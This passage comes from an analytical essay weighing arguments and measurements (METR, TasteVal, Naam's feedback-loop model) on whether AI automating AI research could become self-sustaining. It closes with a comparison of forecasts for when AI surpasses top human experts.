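METR's assessment is good evidence for the first step. Patel's other evidence is mostly about how much people use AI. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of users increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day during the summer. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Neither figure shows how much more the researchers discovered.

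For the second step, Patel points out that mathematicians want understanding, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a recipe works. Trying thousands of combinations is a poor way to build a mathematical theory but a reasonable way to improve a training method. Patel's example is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier, because others already knew that its central mechanism, attention, was useful. TasteVal's results fit this step well, since combining published components was enough to compete with experts there.

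Patel points out that AI researchers can improve training data without experts from every field, because they can do the filtering and produce the synthetic text behind most recent improvements themselves. This point is stronger for pretraining than for teaching a model medicine or management, where good examples may have to come from practitioners.

The fourth step requires much more than METR has measured. Patel imagines as much progress in one year as in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Under the assumptions in Cotra's calculation, those six years had twelve units of progress, six from software and six from compute. In one year, compute would add one unit, so software would have to add eleven. That takes 121 times the labour, about twelve times Cotra's estimate of the present speedup, before allowing for improvements becoming harder to find. Large numbers of AI researchers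 might provide that labour, but this is a long extrapolation from a doubling at one company.

The last step depends on progress being general. Patel accepts that GPT-6 is still worse than people at almost everything, but argues that it does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did and that another leap of that size would bring similar improvements. This is plausible for most fields, but it doesn't establish that models would surpass the best experts in every field, because they started much further behind in some.

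### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, accepts that AI helps to improve AI but doubts that the process will run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

A simple model shows what this means. Suppose each unit of progress makes AI useful enough to produce a further fraction r of a unit. One unit of outside effort then leads to

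1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

units of progress. If r is 0.5, AI doubles the rate of progress and then stops accelerating it. Only when r reaches 1 does progress continue without outside effort. So a doubling, even one due entirely to AI, need not be the start of an explosion.

If Naam's estimate means that r is between 0.1 and 0.2, AI should be speeding up progress by only 11 to 25 per cent. METR's main figures imply a larger speedup. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 in its estimate is 0.72, and a speedup of 1.72 corresponds to an r of about 0.4. The loop would then need to be about two and a half times stronger, not five to ten. This assumes that the acceleration has settled, and r would be higher if it is still building up. Naam wrote in September, before METR published, and one step of the argument, that there were no signs of acceleration, now looks weak.

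The argument about diminishing returns has held up better. In a second post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) notes that experiments per researcher at OpenAI rose by only 60 per cent while token use rose 124-fold, or about 7 per cent more experiments for each doubling of tokens. Some of the extra tokens may have gone into choosing better experiments, which a count would miss, but the ratio is still a useful corrective to figures about spending.

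Naam also argues that running many agents in parallel makes research faster without making the agents much better at hard problems. The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't settle this, because nobody knows whether a single agent would have found it given enough time.

A different calculation puts the loop closer to the threshold. Jaffe and Sherburn use a model by Cunningham and colleagues in which progress becomes self-sustaining if research effort grows by at least 0.154 (on a logarithmic scale) for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate growth of about 0.09 from reported gains, but their estimate leaves out research taste. TasteVal's trend would add 0.151 per point to the effective compute for experiments. If AI ran the whole laboratory, this would make progress self-sustaining across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible.

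That result depends on nearly complete automation. If a third of the research budget still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of the assumptions, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. Even a small share of remaining human work could therefore determine whether the loop sustains itself.

### Goals that nobody has written down

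The researchers on Patel's panel worried mostly about that remaining work. O'Neill distinguishes research with a clear target, which AI can already optimise, from the open-ended science behind a paradigm shift. In 张's account, O'Neill's example is the shift from DeepMind's attempt to reach intelligence through games to Alec Radford's decision at OpenAI to predict the next token in large amounts of text. O'Neill attributes that shift to human intuition and sees no guarantee that any number of language models would find the next one.

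Schulman's recollection of OpenAI's early days illustrates the same difficulty. Researchers there suspected that reducing prediction error would not lead to intelligence, because the interesting parts of language make up so little of the error that noise would drown them out. Patel now uses prediction error as his leading example of a measure that AI can optimise. It was just as easy to calculate back then, but people had to discover that it was worth optimising.

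This is a serious objection to full automation, but Patel could reply that people might keep choosing the goals while AI does nearly everything else. A field that tests ideas ten times as fast should find out sooner which goals are worth pursuing, if the tests are affordable. O'Neill's worry would remain if the next idea were so different from current methods that no human or AI thought to test it.

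Millidge says an independent loop would require AI to propose a goal, pursue it, judge the result and propose another, without going off course over a long period. The poor results on METR's evaluation-design task suggest that models still struggle with at least one of these. Schulman says weak judgement limits the benefit of strengths elsewhere. He told Patel that a model that writes far more code than a person "doesn't make you 100X more productive".

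The slowest part of the research process limits its overall pace. If AI does 90 per cent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes ten times as fast. At 99 per cent, it goes a hundred times as fast. So even if the gap Millidge worries about, between training tasks and the real world, affects only a small share of tasks, it could still hold back progress considerably.

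### A sceptic's forecast from March 2025

Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, predicted that no known method would lead to general AI. The post is a useful test of scepticism because it is specific about what reasoning models would fail to do:

| Expectation in March 2025 | What has happened since |
| --- | --- |
| Models up to GPT-6 will bring subtle improvements and meaningless benchmark gains | Wrong: Patel credits GPT-6 with the ability to solve Millennium Prize problems |
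| Reports of AI making discoveries by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics, where an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in one attempt |
| Longer chains of thought probably won't lead to mathematics being "solved" | Doubtful: famous problems have fallen, but others remain open and people still choose the questions |
| Reward training won't "meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification" | Unsettled: some transfer, but weaker results on judgement |
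| No autonomous engineers ten times as productive as people | Unsettled: staff at Anthropic report large gains, but in their own productivity |

Ruthenis allowed for one exception. If AI solved mathematics, the consequences would be hard to estimate and might invalidate the other predictions. Whether AI has met that condition as of 2026 depends on what "solved" means, but it has certainly come much closer than Ruthenis expected.

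The post's weakest assumption was that a model can solve only problems whose solutions are in its training data and others very close to them. The published proofs use known techniques, but they solve problems nobody had solved before. Ruthenis's criticism of benchmarks has more support. The post objected that METR's early tasks were cleaner than real work. The drop in TasteVal scores when the scoring method was hidden suggests the same problem, though on only four tasks.

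### Forecasts and what they are forecasts of

The current forecasts differ in date by more than twenty years, and they don't all concern the same event:

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% chance before 2028, depending on the author |
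| Schulman, September 2026 | AI better than top experts at all cognitive work done on a computer | 3 to 4 years |
| Millidge, September 2026 | The same | About 5 years |
| O'Neill, September 2026 | The same | 5 to 10 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, April and May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this happens by 2100 | Median 2047 |
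| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April and May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 |

Definitions explain little of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that beats a good professional, which is easier than beating the best one, yet its dates are the latest. Its question is stricter in that it says "every", so a single occupation where AI falls short is enough to delay the date. Millidge expects a long tail of work that AI could learn in principle but that nobody has spent the compute to teach it. Timing also matters, because the institute's forecasters answered before most of the year's results in mathematics.

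None of these forecasts depends on reward training alone. Patel and the AI Futures Project expect AI researchers to improve all of model development, including pretraining and architecture. The panel discussed new base models and continual learning, and the institute's question covers any method that produces the result. Ruthenis expected little from scaling current methods but still guessed that the missing ideas would take only 5 to 15 years.

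The earliest forecast dates for superintelligence are sensitive to a few measurements. Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's trend into the AI Futures Project's model, using parameters that its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, chose in August. This moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028 and raised the chance of it arriving before 2030 from 46 to 69 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skills they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as those they did. The AI Futures Project's own November update, which moved its dates much earlier, relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.
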